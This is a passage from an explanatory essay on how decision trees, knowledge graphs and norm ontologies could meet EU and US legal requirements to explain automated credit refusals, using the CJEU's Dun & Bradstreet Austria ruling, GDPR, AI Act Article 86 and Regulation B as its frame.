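Some researchers want to build ethical rules into the structure itself. An ontology of norms represents what people or machines must do, may do and must not do, as well as facts. IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, provides ontologies of this kind for robots and automated systems. Its definitions and axioms cover norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. The standard gives designers a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't specify which norms a bank should adopt.

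The main advantage is that people can inspect and dispute such rules. Suppose the bank's ontology forbids loans with repayments above 40% of the borrower's income. If the reasoner refuses Ana under this rule, the rule appears in her minimal axiom set. A consumer group could then argue that 40% is too strict, and the bank could change that one axiom and see which decisions change. A network trained on past refusals might have learned much the same policy, but the group would have no written rule to dispute.

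Conflicting norms are harder to handle. Suppose the bank adds a norm that it must treat applicants alike if they are equally likely to repay. Ben's repayments would take 45% of his income, but his family would help, so he is as likely to repay as people who got loans. The new norm requires the bank to lend to him and the old one forbids it. In ordinary logic that is a contradiction, so the designers have to rank the norms, which is a further moral choice. Some conflicts are worse because no ranking lets a model satisfy all the norms. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model that predicts reoffending cannot be equally reliable, catch the same share of reoffenders and have equal false positive rates across groups.

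Many of the terms are also contested. The Eastgate tree satisfies the norm "no decision may rest on a protected trait" if the ontology lists ethnicity as a protected trait but not the applicant's district. The bank could extend the norm to any feature that reveals ethnicity, but it would then need a limit on how much a feature may reveal. Learning that an applicant lives in Eastgate raises the chance that they belong to the minority from 20% to 67%. Someone has to decide whether a rise to 30% would be too much, and once they pick a number, the axiom will look as definite as "every person is a physical object".

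Written norms seem worth having where the rules are fairly clear, as with a legal limit on repayments. They turn vague disagreements into specific ones. But a reasoner can only check whether a decision is consistent with the norms, so a bank with bad norms could pass every check.

### "Actually applied": the EU ruling of 2025

The law has mostly taken a different approach. It gives people information so that they can object for themselves.

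An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had arrived at her score. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good.

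In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the firm must explain to CK, the person assessed, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the firm must give one even if the system is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court said it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one she had seen, the firm must also explain how it reached the real one.

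In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court stressed that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets the right similarly, as a right to an account sufficient for people to check and contest the result.

How would the three structures do? The court didn't discuss them, so what follows is a reading of its criteria:

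- **A path.** If the bank runs the tree, Ana's path in plain words would probably be enough, especially with the changes that would have got her the loan. A path from a surrogate describes a procedure that the bank didn't apply, so it should fail. So should 500 paths through a random forest, because they are neither concise nor easy to follow.
- **A graph.** The chain from Ana to Delmar's insolvent owner shows which facts the bank used, but not what it did with them. The bank would have to add its rule about insolvent owners. If a link predictor guessed her employer, she would need to know that it was a guess.
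- **A minimal axiom set.** This contains both the facts and the rules, and it is short. In logical notation it would be as unhelpful as a formula, so the bank would have to translate it. If there are several sets, showing her only one could lead her to contest the wrong ground.

The word "actually" comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, but a bank could follow the court's example about different data with much less than a readable model. It could change Ana's income, run its neural network again and report that she would have got the loan with an income of €36,000. That would be true of the network even though nobody could say how it works. Ana would not learn whether her postcode mattered unless the bank had tried changing that too.

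SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes this kind of result as technically correct but almost useless to the person who receives it. It cites German research that found the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, also finds these methods inadequate, and argues for "justifiable AI" and a broad reading of the word "explanation". That seems right for the Eastgate tree, because "you would have got the loan if you lived elsewhere" describes well what the tree does but doesn't justify the decision.

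Companies often object that their models are trade secrets. Austrian law generally barred access on that ground, but the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

### Loans with a human in the loop

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having Marta, its loan officer, sign every refusal. This probably won't work if she just follows the score. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* that, under a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

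Newer rules on consumer credit leave less room for argument. According to SmarterArticles, they have applied since 20 November 2026 and cover any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. Ana could ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She could also ask for a person to be involved, give her own view and request a review of the decision. Her path would show the logic but not the risks, so the bank should add the accuracy of her leaf.

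Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies to people affected by a decision that someone bases on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they are entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New Application Dates for High-Risk AI System Rules*.

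An Austrian government manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives 2 August 2026 as the right's start date. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the think tank FPF confirms that the 2026 amendment didn't change the AI Act's general start date, and Article 86 isn't on the list of postponed provisions. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. The right therefore seems to be in force but not yet to apply to anything, and Ana probably can't rely on it before that date. Even then, the amended law generally covers systems already in use only once their design changes significantly.

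A path alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it describes the model's result but not the model's role in the decision. Ana would also need to know whether Marta could overrule the tree, and what else she considered. A knowledge graph could help by recording the decision's provenance, separately from the model's reasoning. It could link the tree's output, Marta's notes and the final decision, and show who did what. A minimal axiom set also leaves out the model's role, unless the ontology describes the bank's procedure.

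Article 86 may add little for borrowers, since it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are turned down to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, "you failed to reach the required score" is not an adequate reason. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't leave out a principal reason just because its connection to repayment is hard to see. Listing more than four reasons, however, is unlikely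 to help the applicant.

Ana's notice could therefore list only "income" and "length of employment". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it needn't mention €30,000 or two years. This is less information than the CJEU seems to require, and much less than her path contains.

If the lender runs a decision tree, the applicant's path through it supplies these reasons almost directly. The lender should leave out tests that weren't needed and answers that counted in the applicant's favour. For example, someone with a good income and too much debt should get "debts" as a reason, not "income". A surrogate tree is risky here as well, because if the network relied on Ana's credit history and the tree couldn't test it, the notice would omit a principal reason. A chain through a graph could be reduced to "employer's parent company is insolvent", and a minimal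 axiom set could be reduced to the facts it uses about Ana.

None of this would help the applicants in Eastgate, because their notices would correctly give their district as the reason. Until this year, they could also have invoked the "effects test", which had been in Regulation B since 1977. Under that test, a neutral policy could be unlawful if it had an unjustified effect on a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026.

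The law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that lenders still can't legally use stand-ins with the intent to discriminate. But the bank's algorithm selected Eastgate because it predicted repayment, so intent would be very hard to show. The consumer group NCLC objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

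Some states still apply a similar test. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the law firm Steptoe cites new rules in New Jersey and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination by ethnicity in services such as lending, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A bank that had to defend the Eastgate tree in Europe would therefore have to state the tree's purpose, which does not appear in any of its paths.

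### What Ana needs to contest the refusal

The information Ana needs depends on her objection:

| Objection | What she needs |
|---|---|
| The bank has a fact about her wrong. | The data it used |
| The bank didn't follow its own rule. | The rule it actually applied, and a way to check |
| Her case is unusual. | The purpose of the rule, and a person who can make an exception |
| The rule is unfair. | Its effects on other applicants, and the bank's reasons for keeping it |

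A faithful path, chain or minimal axiom set helps most with the first objection. If Ana sees "less than two years in the job", she can check whether the bank has her correct start date.

It is harder for her to check that the bank followed its rule. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert proposed giving her other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could see whether the firm had calculated hers the same way. The CJEU ruled that a firm that considers such information protected must give it to the authority or court, not necessarily to her. The bank also needs to have kept the evidence. Stan and colleagues recommend keeping records of rule paths, broken constraints and the version of the model in use. They found only a minority of the studies they reviewed linked explanations explicitly to policies or risk controls.

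On the third objection, the GDPR gives people the right to have a human involved, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. These rights help Ana little if Marta can only read the path back to her, so Marta needs the authority to depart from the tree's result.

As with the hospital's algorithm, Ana can't show on her own that the rule is unfair, because the evidence concerns other people. A regulator or equality body could more easily collect it. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain companies' documentation when they need it for their work, through the authorities that supervise AI systems. The documentation would help only if it contained results for different groups.

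*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that a right to an explanation should cover any evidence that helps people understand how a decision came about, not just the output of explanation software. It also questions whether an organisation should automate a decision if it can't give people enough support to contest it. For a bank, that could mean using the tree only for advice and leaving refusals to Marta.
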